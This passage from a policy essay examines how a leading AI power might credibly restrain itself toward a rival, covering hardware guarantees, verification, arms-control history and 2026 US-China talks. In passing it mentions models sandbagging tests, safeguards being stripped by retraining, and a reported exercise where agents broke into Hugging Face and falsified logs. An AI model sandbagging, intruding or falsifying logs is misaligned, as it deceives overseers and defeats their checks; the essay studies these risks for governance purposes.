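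The rules for using AI inside the government could help in a smaller way. They could limit who has access to models without safeguards, require audits when anyone removes a safeguard, and require officials to make any changes to the rules publicly. A president who wanted to misuse the models would then face some delay and embarrassment. But a president can usually cancel a presidential order, such as a memorandum that forbids first strikes, by signing another one. A law is harder to undo, although a Congress that expected a quick and profitable victory might repeal it or consent to a first strike.

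### American self-restraint after 1945

At the end of the Second World War, the United States chose to exercise much of its enormous power through institutions. Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2000) argues that the winner of a great war can dominate other states, withdraw, or build an order that they will accept. Between 1944 and 1951, the Americans led the creation of the United Nations, the Bretton Woods financial institutions, NATO and several alliances in Asia. In Ikenberry's account, they gave up some freedom of action, and in exchange other countries committed to arrangements that would favour the United States for decades.

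He says that such institutions "limit the returns to power". A country that loses a dispute need not fear losing everything, because the rules restrict what the winner can do with its advantage. An AI leader would need to offer something similar. Ikenberry (2005), in *Power and liberal order*, adds that the openness of American politics made the country's behaviour easier to predict and gave allies chances to influence its decisions.

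Most of Ikenberry's evidence concerns allies, but one case involves a rival. At the end of the Cold War, the Soviet Union accepted a united and more powerful Germany inside NATO with little resistance. Ikenberry thinks Soviet leaders did so partly because Western institutions made it less likely that the West would take advantage of them. This is encouraging, since a declining power accepted a large shift against it without a war. But the Soviet Union also had thousands of nuclear weapons to protect it, and Moscow later complained that NATO's eastward expansion had betrayed its trust.

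Neorealists, who explain alliances mainly by the balance of power, expected multilateral alliances to lose influence once the Soviet threat disappeared. Ikenberry argues in *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* that they underestimated how strongly institutions bind their members. NATO's survival supports him, but it is weak evidence of American self-restraint, because an alliance can last for decades without ever stopping its strongest member from doing what it wants.

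Ikenberry concedes that the United States tried to bind others while leaving itself as free as possible. Harsher critics, such as Chalmers Johnson, whom he cites, see the American system of alliances as a form of empire. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq without clear authority from the Security Council and over the objections of France and Germany, both NATO allies. Two years later, Ikenberry wrote that America's unrivalled power and the loss of a threat shared with its allies had made it easier for the country to act unilaterally. He still expected it to return to rules and institutions, partly to prepare for a time when China, India and others would be stronger.

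Ikenberry argues that a larger lead makes it easier for the strongest state to trade restraint for lasting agreements, since it has more to offer and weaker states have more to fear. Patell and Guest argue that a larger lead makes promises harder to believe. These claims are compatible, because a very strong leader may find it easy to get others to sign an agreement and also easy to break it later. The United States had two reasons to keep its word after 1945. It needed allies against the Soviet Union, and it had cause to prepare for a time when its lead would be smaller. An AI leader that expected to stay ahead forever would have neither reason.

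Suppose that membership of an institution brings the leader benefits worth 0.5 a year, and that the leader would lose them by breaking its promise to the rival. With the same discounting as before, these benefits are worth 5 in total, more than the 4 the leader would gain from a breach. If AI then replaced most of what the leader's partners provide, so that membership brought only 0.1 a year, the benefits would be worth 1 in total. The leader could break its promise, lose all its partners and still gain 3 overall.

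## Making a breach impossible or visible in time

A leader can become so powerful that almost no penalty would deter it, so its rival may want it to give up the ability to break its promise. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a step taken now that makes a later breach very difficult or impossible. If the guarantee worked perfectly, the rival would not need to worry about who governed the leader or how much that government stood to gain from a breach.

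Real guarantees would be imperfect. How good they need to be depends on what the leader loses if it tries to get around them and fails. In the earlier case, an aggressive leader would gain 40 by subjugating its rival. If it would lose only 2 by failing, it will try unless the guarantee cuts its chance of success below about 5%. If it would lose 20, cutting that chance below one in three is enough to deter it.

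### AI systems that cannot or will not help

The leader could build AI systems that lack the abilities most likely to give it a decisive strategic advantage, such as weapon design and hacking. Patell and Guest expect these abilities to appear anyway as systems improve generally, so developers would have to remove or suppress them. The rival would need proof that every powerful system in the country lacked them. Developers already test for dangerous abilities, but a low score doesn't prove the ability is missing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists "sandbagging", in which a system does worse on a test than it could, as an open problem in testing.

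This guarantee would also require the leader to give up much of what it wanted AI for, because a system that knew too little to design a weapon would probably be a poor engineer.

Alternatively, the leader could keep the abilities but train its systems to refuse to use them against other states, even on the government's orders. Developers already train systems to follow model specifications, which are documents that set out how a system should behave. Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for sovereignty to these documents, which the United States has already promised in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China.

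Treaty-following AI is a similar idea. The system would treat the text of a treaty as a limit on the orders it accepts, so one that followed the UN Charter would refuse to help with an unlawful attack. But governments can dispute what a treaty permits. The Charter allows self-defence, and the American government partly justified its 2025 strikes on Iran as helping another country defend itself. A treaty-following system would have to judge such claims or defer to someone else. If it deferred to the president, the president could lift the restriction with a legal memo.

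Either kind of refusal would require the rival to know what the rules were, whether the system obeyed them, and whether the armed forces were actually using that system. The rules are easy to write, but in 2026 nobody can make a system follow them reliably. Users have repeatedly got systems to do things the developers had forbidden. Patell and Guest still see some value in a rule that officials could get around, because it would signal that the government cared about sovereignty. If officials had to change the rule in public, the rival would also get a warning.

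### Chips that enforce agreed rules

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the restrictions into the hardware. Devices called flexHEGs would enclose an AI chip and a second, secure processor in a tamper-proof casing. The secure processor would monitor the instructions and data entering and leaving the AI chip and block any computation that broke the agreed rules. If someone tried to open the casing, the chip would stop working.

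Nora Ammann, who helped design flexHEGs, and Hastings-Woodhouse explain in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (2025) that software updates could change a flexHEG's rules, but only if enough of the authorized parties approved. The device would check compliance locally, so it wouldn't have to send anyone's secrets abroad.

The chip could block its own use in a very large training run, for example, or stop a model's weights from moving to chips without the device. But it couldn't detect bad intentions. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of searching a computer system for weaknesses, which can help someone either repair the system or attack it. The rules would therefore have to restrict broad kinds of work and would sometimes block harmless projects.

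China would also have to trust that an American-designed chip contained what the published plans showed. Harack and colleagues say that verifying the whole structure of a finished advanced chip is infeasible, except perhaps by methods that destroy it. Inspectors could destructively test a random sample. If 1% of the chips were faulty, a sample of 300 would include at least one about 95% of the time. At roughly $30,000 a chip, the sample would cost around $9 million, which is little for a treaty between great powers. Recognizing a faulty chip would be harder. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list matching a scanned chip to its design as an unsolved research problem.

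The extra circuits might not take up much space. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a related design with 10,000 small security blocks on each chip. With up to 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would use at most 400 million of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100, or 0.5%.

Time is a bigger obstacle. The same paper reports that no working prototypes exist of chips that measure and limit their own use in this way. It cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to become widespread. If work started in earnest at the end of 2026, they would be widespread between about 2032 and 2034. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that even then, older chips would keep running for years with few or no guarantees.

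America's proposed Chip Security Act has a different purpose, which is to make companies such as Nvidia do more to stop smuggling to China. The version a House committee passed in March did not require location tracking or remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Eastland later reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. The act would help Washington find out where exported chips go, but it would give Beijing no information about American data centres.

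### Weapons that fire only in defence

In 1987 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons whose design limits or prevents their use in attack. Patell and Guest apply the idea to weapons developed with AI. Such a weapon would stay locked unless its sensors and software determined that someone had attacked its owner.

A simpler version would lock the weapon according to its location. For example, a missile could disable itself on entering a particular country's airspace. A machine can work out where it is much more easily than it can decide who started a war. Nuclear weapons already have electronic locks that prevent an unauthorized launch, but these restrain individual officers, not the government that holds the codes.

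The rival would need to verify that the locks worked, that nobody could remove them, and that the leader wasn't building replacement weapons without locks. Locked weapons would also have to make up a large part of the leader's arsenal, since the leader could attack with the rest. Active shields remain speculative in 2026, and checking them would be harder than checking a data centre. Harack and colleagues think states' ability to verify detailed rules for AI weapons is very limited today and would still be limited after five years of serious effort. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* asks how to stop an army from swapping the restricted chip for an ordinary one when war breaks out.

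The weapon's owner could also feed it false evidence of an attack to unlock it, and an enemy could try to hide a real attack to keep it locked. Patell and Guest expect this to complicate the negotiations, because each government would argue for a test that it secretly knew how to fool.

The most recent political agreement on military AI is far more modest. In November 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this commitment. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The agreement might prevent an accidental war, but it wouldn't protect either country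 from a first strike ordered by a human.

### Assets that lock themselves

Automatic degradation works in the opposite way to an active shield. The leader's weapons would work normally, but if sensors detected that the leader had struck first, some of its most valuable assets would lock or destroy themselves. Patell and Guest give the example of a switch that cuts the power to important military data centres. Automatic degradation is similar to putting assets in escrow, except that there is no third party for the leader to bribe or frighten. The automatic return of UN sanctions on Iran worked similarly, though a government had to start the process.

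The rival would have to check the sensors, the switch and the assets, and make sure the leader had no spare data centre outside the switch's control. This idea is also speculative in 2026.

False alarms are the mechanism's greatest danger. If it had a 1% chance of going off by mistake each year, it would have about a 10% chance of doing so at least once in a decade. A false alarm during a crisis could shut down the leader's defences, and an enemy might try to cause one. The designers could add an override, but a dominant leader could use it to escape punishment. They could instead make the shutdown temporary, which would limit the damage from a false alarm but also reduce the penalty for a breach.

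### Problems that all these guarantees share

A lock restrains only the systems that have it, so a leader could show inspectors its restrained systems and build an unrestrained one elsewhere. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe what a search for secret projects would involve. They aim to stop everyone, including the leader, from building superintelligence, but a rival worried about a hidden American system would need much the same search.

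Under their draft treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. It would track new chips from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Training runs of more than 10<sup>22</sup> operations would need approval, and runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> would be illegal. The limit in Forethought's draft for a joint project is a thousand times higher than the level at which this ban starts, which gives some idea of how intrusive the search would be.

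Retraining is another common problem. Anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests. If inspectors approve a model on Monday, the rival needs to know on Friday that nobody has changed it since.

A restrained AI system could also invent something that people can use dangerously without the system's help. Suppose it designs cheap ocean sensors for studying fish, and the leader's navy then uses them to find the rival's submarines. The system has refused no request and broken no rule, but the rival's deterrent is weaker. To prevent this, the leader would have to keep AI out of much ordinary research.

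The restrictions may also disappear when an AI system helps to build its successor. Patell and Guest suggest that each system could refuse to help build a successor that lacked the same guarantee. This would have to work every time. If each new generation had a 95% chance of keeping the guarantee, it would have only about a 60% chance of surviving ten generations. A method that permanently locked in respect for sovereignty could also be dangerous, because it could lock in much worse goals and prevent developers from correcting them.

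Monitoring also produces false alarms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites software that could tell AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy, though only where nobody was trying to hide anything. Suppose it examined 1,000 jobs, of which ten were forbidden training runs, and was right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would flag nine or ten of the forbidden runs but also about 50 permitted jobs. A nervous rival might treat some of those false alarms as proof of betrayal and launch the attack that monitoring was meant to prevent. The two governments would need an agreed way to investigate an alarm before either acted on it.

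### What verification has to show

Baker and colleagues divide the task of checking an AI agreement into four parts. The rival must be able to confirm that:

1. the leader trained and used its declared models in the way it claims;
2. those models have the required properties, such as refusing certain requests;
3. the leader has accounted for all the work done in its known data centres;
4. it has no hidden data centres or large, scattered collections of chips.

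They propose six layers of verification, each of which could eventually provide separate evidence. The methods and weaknesses in the table come from their paper. The dates also draw on estimates in Harack and colleagues and in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

| Layer | How it would work | When it could be available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep records of their work for confidential checks | Some features exist now; new ones need about five and a half to eight years | Both sides must trust the chip's makers |
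| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Perhaps months for a first version, years for wide use | Nobody has proved that the comparison works reliably |
| Power meters and other sensors | Trusted computers repeat part of the work and check that the total matches the power used | Perhaps months for a first version, years for wide use | Methods for spotting faked work are unfinished |
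| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Now | It depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Now | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Now | Third parties find the evidence hard to check |

Using several layers makes cheating much riskier. If each of the six layers independently had a 50% chance of catching a violation, all six would miss only one violation in 64. But a secret site might have no monitoring devices, leaving only the three layers that rely on people, which would miss one violation in eight.

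Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the hardware layers until research makes substantial progress. Their scheme also covers only work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. That includes training a frontier model, but a leader might need fewer chips or less time to attack with a model it already had.

Harack and colleagues are more optimistic, even though they deliberately make pessimistic assumptions. They assume, for example, that developers can spread training across many small data centres and that better algorithms will rapidly reduce the number of chips needed. They still think states could verify rules for data centres after about five years of serious effort, though they can't yet. They consider joint projects verifiable already, because members of a shared institution can see what it is doing.

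One proposed method would let a rival check a model without seeing it. The leader's data centre would record each computation as a cryptographic commitment, a short code that identifies the data without revealing it. The leader would later take the data to a neutral data centre that both countries had helped to build and secure. Computers there would use the code to confirm that the leader had brought the right data, and then run the rival's tests on it. Only the results would leave the building. The tests would be kept secret from the leader so it couldn't train a model just to pass them.

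Parts of this already work. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a trial in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected each other's code and ran it on private data. He thinks the technology is probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not rely on it to keep state secrets if the United States or China tried hard to break it. A rival facing the world's best AI hackers would have even more reason for caution.

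Other tools are less advanced. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) found that many looked feasible but were often still only ideas. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports some progress since then. Amodo, an engineering company with a stake in the field, is testing network taps on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the safeguards and publishes the results, including the failures. These experiments are useful, but a working system would have to cover every large data centre in the United States. If the five-year estimate is right and serious work begins now, the tools will arrive in about 2031, which may be too late to support the promise at the current pace of AI progress.

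### Detection that comes too late

Even good verification is useless if it detects a breach too late for the rival to respond. Suppose the leader needs 20 days after breaking its promise to subjugate its rival, and the rival needs 10 days to respond. The rival then has to know about the breach by day 10. Monthly inspections wouldn't guarantee that, since the leader could begin the day after the inspectors left.

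Nuclear inspectors estimate a country's breakout time, which is how long it would need to make enough material for one bomb, and visit often enough to catch an attempt before it succeeds. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out that nobody can predict AI progress well enough to do the same. They conclude that an AI agreement should block violations in advance, because a penalty may come too late to matter.

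The danger is real, but blocking and detection can work together. Suppose the leader had to spend 25 days replacing locked chips or retraining a model before it could begin the 20-day operation. The rival could then discover the breach on day 30 and respond by day 40, five days before the operation was complete. Even a temporary lock is therefore useful, as long as the rival can see someone starting to remove it.

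Faster AI would reduce this margin. If the 20-day operation took only eight days, the rival couldn't respond in time even if it noticed the start immediately, unless the lock delayed the operation. Secrecy reduces the margin too. Harack and colleagues suggest that governments might accept inspections more readily if these took place after the work's secrets had become less sensitive, but each day of waiting would give the rival one day less warning.

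For early warning to be useful, the rival must also still have an effective response. If it can only protest, it doesn't matter much whether it learns of the breach on day one or day 30.

### Leaving the rival able to retaliate

The least technical guarantee is for the leader to leave its rival's nuclear deterrent alone. It could limit its missile defences, stay out of the rival's nuclear command networks and avoid building systems to track its submarines. The rival would still want to check these promises, but it could also protect itself by hiding or adding weapons, much as Fearon expects. It would know how many of its own submarines were at sea without having to understand the leader's AI models.

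Retaliation would also hurt a leader much more than most penalties it could arrange for itself. Suppose the leader would gain 40 by disarming its rival but lose 100 if it tried and the rival struck back. It would attack only if its chance of success were above about 71%. If AI raised the gain to 400 and the loss stayed the same, that threshold would fall to 20%, although a richer country would probably also have more to lose.

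The United States and the Soviet Union made a bargain of this kind in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. Each agreed not to defend its whole territory against long-range missiles. The treaty allowed each country two small defended areas with up to 100 interceptors apiece, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one. Each side had far more warheads than such a defence could stop, so neither could hope to strike first and then block the retaliation.

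The treaty was fairly easy to verify, because a national missile defence needs huge radars that take years to build and are visible from space. In 1983 American satellites found one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty didn't allow it. The Soviet government denied the violation for years, admitted it in 1989 and later took the radar down. The delay did little harm, since the radar never went into service.

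The treaty let either country leave with six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, arguing that the treaty stopped the United States from defending itself against terrorists and hostile smaller states. President Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. It took effect in June 2002, and the next day Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, an arms treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles.

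This example is discouraging because the United States signed the treaty with an equal and left after the Soviet Union had collapsed, when the United States was by far the strongest country in the world. But leaving broke no rule, and Russia was still safe from a disarming strike because it had thousands of warheads and the planned American defence was small. By the end of 2017 the United States had only 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to protect it from long-range missiles. Meanwhile, Russia had developed new nuclear weapons that could get past missile defences, and when Putin presented them in 2018 he blamed the American withdrawal.

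Six months' notice gave Russia plenty of time to adapt because missile defences take many years to build. The same notice could be dangerously short for an AI agreement if the leader could turn a new model into a decisive advantage within that time. A notice period should depend on how long the rival would need to restore its deterrent.

This guarantee wouldn't protect countries without nuclear weapons. It also wouldn't protect China from every kind of pressure, because a threat of nuclear war isn't believable in a dispute over trade. American voters may dislike deliberately remaining exposed to Chinese missiles. In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on a missile shield for the whole country, later named the Golden Dome, to stop attacks from major powers as well as smaller ones. If AI made such a shield much more effective, the United States would have to limit it to keep a promise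 to leave China's deterrent alone.

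## Timing the offer and exchanging concessions in steps

Some guarantees take years to build, so a leader that waits until its advantage is clear will start too late to use them. An early start also helps with bargaining, because two states can agree on limits more easily while neither knows which of them will lead.

### Before anyone knows who will lead

In the running example, the prize is worth 10, and a sudden shift in power leads to a war from which each side expects 4. Suppose both governments think they are equally likely to come out ahead. A pact that made whoever leads pay the other 0.4 a year would leave the leader with 6 and the other with 4. Each government would then expect 5 on average from signing, which is 1 more than it expects from war. Each would also want strong penalties and few loopholes, since it may be the one relying on the pact for protection, whereas a government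 that already knows it will lead has a reason to like loopholes.

An early pact still needs practical arrangements to support it, such as chips located abroad or a neutral data centre. Signing early helps because both sides may accept these arrangements while each can still refuse to go ahead without them.

But a pact may seem unnecessary at that stage. If both governments see only a 5% chance that either will ever get a dangerous lead, the pact is worth 5% of 1, or 0.05, to each of them. Inspections that cost each side 0.1 would then seem a waste of money. If the chance rises to 50%, the pact is worth 0.5 to each, but by then they probably know who is ahead.

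The United States and China are somewhere in between. The American lead is probably several months, and Chinese leaders may well expect to close it, so they can imagine having to keep a promise as well as receiving one. That makes this a fairly good time to propose a rule that binds whoever leads.

### An offer that raises the alarm

A government that promises not to abuse an overwhelming advantage implies that it expects to have one. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts don't see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. They view the competition as gradual, and think that putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. An American promise never to subjugate China might be the first official sign that such a moment is coming.

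In the earlier illustration, the rival waited because it saw only a 30% chance that the leader would gain a decisive advantage. Suppose the offer convinces the rival that this chance is 50%. If the rival still sees a 50% chance that the leader would abuse that advantage, the overall risk rises from 15% to 25%, above its 20% threshold, and it attacks. The offer would have to lower the rival's estimate of the chance of abuse to 40% just to bring the risk back to the threshold, so a weak promise could provoke an attack that the rival would not otherwise have made.

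The leader can limit this danger by making the promise mutual and saying nothing about who is ahead. It could also begin with something that already worries both governments, such as accidents or terrorists. But a vague promise about shared dangers does little to reassure a rival that already fears the leader.

### Slowing the shift in power

The rival in the running example attacked because its chance of winning a war was about to fall from 50% to 10% in one year. Suppose the chance will fall only to 40%. A war next year would then be worth 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 to the rival, so the leader would have to give the rival at least 3 to avoid war. If the rival waits, it gets at most this year's whole yield plus the discounted value of next year's position, or 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. A war now is worth 4, so the rival still attacks.

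If its chance of winning falls only to 45%, a war next year is worth 3.5. Waiting is then worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15, which is more than a war now, so peace holds. The year after, its chance can fall from 45% to 40% without causing a war, because a war is then worth 3.5 and waiting is worth up to 3.7. Spreading the ten-point fall over two years therefore avoids the war it would cause in one.

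Even the fall from 50% to 10% would be bearable if it happened evenly over six years. The leader would have to hand over the whole yield in the first year and a little less each year after, down to about two-thirds in the sixth. It could then stop paying. The rival would receive 4 in total and the leader would keep 6, the same split as if the leader promised 0.4 a year forever. But the rival would have to trust that permanent promise long after losing the power to enforce it. Under the six-year schedule, it is still strong enough each year to insist on that year's payment.

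Slowing the shift can therefore replace part of the promise. A leader could do this by limiting the growth of its training runs, delaying the military use of new systems, or helping its rival keep up. The rival would still have to believe that no sudden jump was coming, and a leader worried about a third country might be unwilling to slow down. But a slower pace is easier to promise than good behaviour decades from now, because the rival can check the pace while it still has time to react.

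### A deal in small steps

Dividing a large deal into small exchanges also reduces how much each side has to trust the other. Suppose a complete deal would require each side to make concessions worth 10 and bring it benefits worth 15, for a net gain of 5. If they carry it out in two halves, a side that accepts the other's first half and gives nothing in return saves 5. It loses only the 2.5 it would have gained from the second half, so it cheats. If they divide the deal into ten equal steps, a side that cheats on the first step saves 1 and loses the 4.5 it would have gained from the other nine.

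The deal is still weak at its end, because a side that cheats at the last step saves 1 and has nothing further to lose. Both sides can foresee this, so they may cheat at the step before, and at the one before that. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, point out that in standard theory restraint unravels this way whenever the players know the number of rounds. A deal in steps should therefore have no fixed end. In this example, if both sides always see at least a two-thirds chance of another exchange, the future gains are worth at least as much as cheating now.

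A single decisive step can make the whole series of exchanges fail. Suppose the seventh exchange would let the leader disarm its rival. The three exchanges after it are worth only 1.5 to the leader, far less than dominance. The rival would therefore refuse the seventh exchange, so the sixth would become the last and the earlier ones would start to fail too. The 1946 dispute over staging had a similar cause, since neither side would accept the other's timetable for giving up the American bombs.

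Each side should hold back whatever it could neither recover nor do without if the other cheated. For the leader, that means its newest training methods and the weights of its best models. The rival should keep its nuclear deterrent, and enough chips and researchers to restart its own frontier work. The table gives one possible sequence, starting with the least dangerous exchange.

| Exchange | What each side gives | What a cheat could gain |
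|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Prompt warning of accidents that could harm the other | Very little |
| Testing methods | Ways to find dangerous abilities in a model | Hints for training a model to pass the tests |
| Data centres | A list of large sites, and a visit to one of them | Targets for sabotage, and time to hide other sites |
| Rented computing | The leader rents out chips; the rival accepts checks on their use | Extra training until the leader cuts it off |
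| Pace of training | Neither side more than doubles the size of its largest run without the other's agreement | A jump ahead that might be decisive |

The limit on training is the dangerous concession, so it is divided into steps, each a doubling of computing. If a decisive model needed 16 times as much computing as today's largest model, it would be four doublings away. A side that cheated on one step would still be three doublings short. It could try to make all four at once, but a training run that large would be much harder to hide.

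### Restraint, reassurance and resilience

Mazarr's proposal, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, depends on the shift being slow. He expects superintelligence to come from many small advances and to arrive at different times in different fields, so there would be no single moment when one country could impose its will on the others. If he is right, the real situation is closer to the six-year example than to the one-year collapse.

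This is also why he rejects the system of mutual threats that Hendrycks and colleagues propose. He sees no obvious point at which a government should decide that a rival's AI project has gone too far, and he thinks neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could probably block the strike anyway.

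Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise formally not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would make this official doctrine, be open about its posture and avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest it wants to subjugate others. It would also watch foreign AI programmes closely and keep investing so that it didn't fall decisively behind. He emphasises resilience most, which includes dispersing and defending data centres, securing infrastructure and preparing the public for disruption. He wants the country always to be able to retaliate, so that nobody could expect an AI-driven attack to go unpunished.

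He admits that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. The promise not to attack is also a smaller concession than it looks, since he thinks such an attack is impractical. It would protect a rival's AI projects but would not settle what the leader may do with its own, which worries the rival more. The demonstrated restraint he proposes partly addresses that worry. His measures also conflict somewhat, because a leader that hides and disperses its data centres makes it harder for anyone to confirm what it is building.

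His other prediction, that the greater danger would be a string of separate incidents, has held up fairly well. He thought the first might come within months. VOA, citing Reuters, later reported that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to conceal it. Both governments can discuss incidents like this regardless of who is ahead.

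### When a race suits neither side

Staying level through investment could easily turn into a race. Abraham and colleagues use game theory to work out when two countries would both prefer to hold back. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. One of them is certain to reach AGI first and receive a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the other has a chance x of winning, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, the expected harm from dangers such as an AGI that nobody can control.

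A country that accelerates while the other holds back raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. Its expected gain is (0.5 − x) × (A − B), which it weighs against c. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the gain is 0.25 × 8 = 2.

| What the countries do | Results if c is 1 | Results if c is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 each | 6 each |
| One accelerates | 7 for that country, 3 for the other | 5 for that country, 1 for the other |
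| Both accelerate | 5 each | 3 each |

When c is 1, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. Both end up with 5 when they could have had 6, which is the classic prisoner's dilemma. When c is 3, each country prefers to hold back if it expects the other to, but it will accelerate if it expects the other to accelerate, so they still need a way to assure each other. Verification is especially useful here because neither side wants to cheat if it is confident that the other will hold back.

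Sharing the winnings has a similar effect. Suppose the winner must give the loser 3, so the results are 7 and 5. Even when c is only 1, a country that accelerates alone then gets 5.5, so both countries would rather hold back and get 6. Fear of losing has the opposite effect. Abraham and colleagues assume that coming second is still worth something, but if it meant subjugation and a loss of 10, a country would gain by accelerating alone even with c at 3. An assurance about how the winner will treat the loser can therefore reduce the incentive to accelerate, provided that both countries believe it.

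In a second version, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Both hold back at first, and if either accelerates, both do so from then on. The threat of a lasting race deters acceleration only if enough rounds are likely to remain. Suppose c is still 1, and each round without AGI brings each country 1 if both hold back and 0.5 if both race, while a country that accelerates alone gets 1.5. Restraint then lasts if the chance that AGI arrives in a given round is below 50%. Above that, a country would rather accelerate, which is another argument for agreeing early.

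The result also requires both sides to be better off in the meantime under mutual restraint than under mutual racing. That is doubtful, since faster development usually brings companies revenue sooner. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications, such as assuming that the countries are identical and judge the dangers in the same way. The United States may care more about building the best models and China more about spreading their use, in which case coming second would hurt China less.

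Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is more pessimistic about cooperation. In his basic game, the United States and China both do best by sabotaging each other, although cooperation would give them the highest economic growth. Wonder weapons, repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes all worsen the prospects for cooperation. His finding on repeated play conflicts with the hope that a longer game brings restraint, and it suggests that players who can sabotage each other may not wait for future rewards. But he too finds that cooperation becomes possible once the countries face large shared risks, such as misuse or AI that escapes control.

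### The talks of 2026

Governments have started with those shared risks. After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese government announced a dialogue on AI but gave no date. Washington had made no similar announcement when CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bessent kept chip export controls out of the proposal. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reported that he wanted more transparency between the world's two leading AI powers.

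After Trump met President Xi in Washington, the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named with Trump's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist interviewed by VOA, suggested that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents.

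Seven weeks later the channel still wasn't working. Officials mostly contacted each other directly, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Bessent had higher hopes for the next round, in Shenzhen in November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to a speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

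Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. Bessent afterwards stressed the two leaders' unwritten understanding that humans should take part in military decisions. He added that it would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

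The US government remains unwilling to share its lead. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. The sequence above proposes the opposite for rented computing. China can still buy Nvidia's H200 chips under licence, but Bessent said it had ordered few of them.

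Chinese officials speak more warmly about cooperation, though they object to American restrictions. After the United States and nine partners agreed to protect their AI supply chains, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said AI should benefit all humanity and opposed "exclusive groupings". In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), the state newspaper Global Times quoted He Weiwen, a Chinese think-tank researcher, who wanted the United States to take concrete steps to repair the harm from its measures. After the May summit, Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising.

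A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* observes that Beijing has an interest in rules on misuse and crisis communication, but also sees AI agents as a chance to leap ahead. It will probably pursue both. Washington and Beijing could therefore agree on warnings about accidents fairly soon while remaining far apart on anything that would slow either of them down. Their presidents are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

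### Would the rival cheat?

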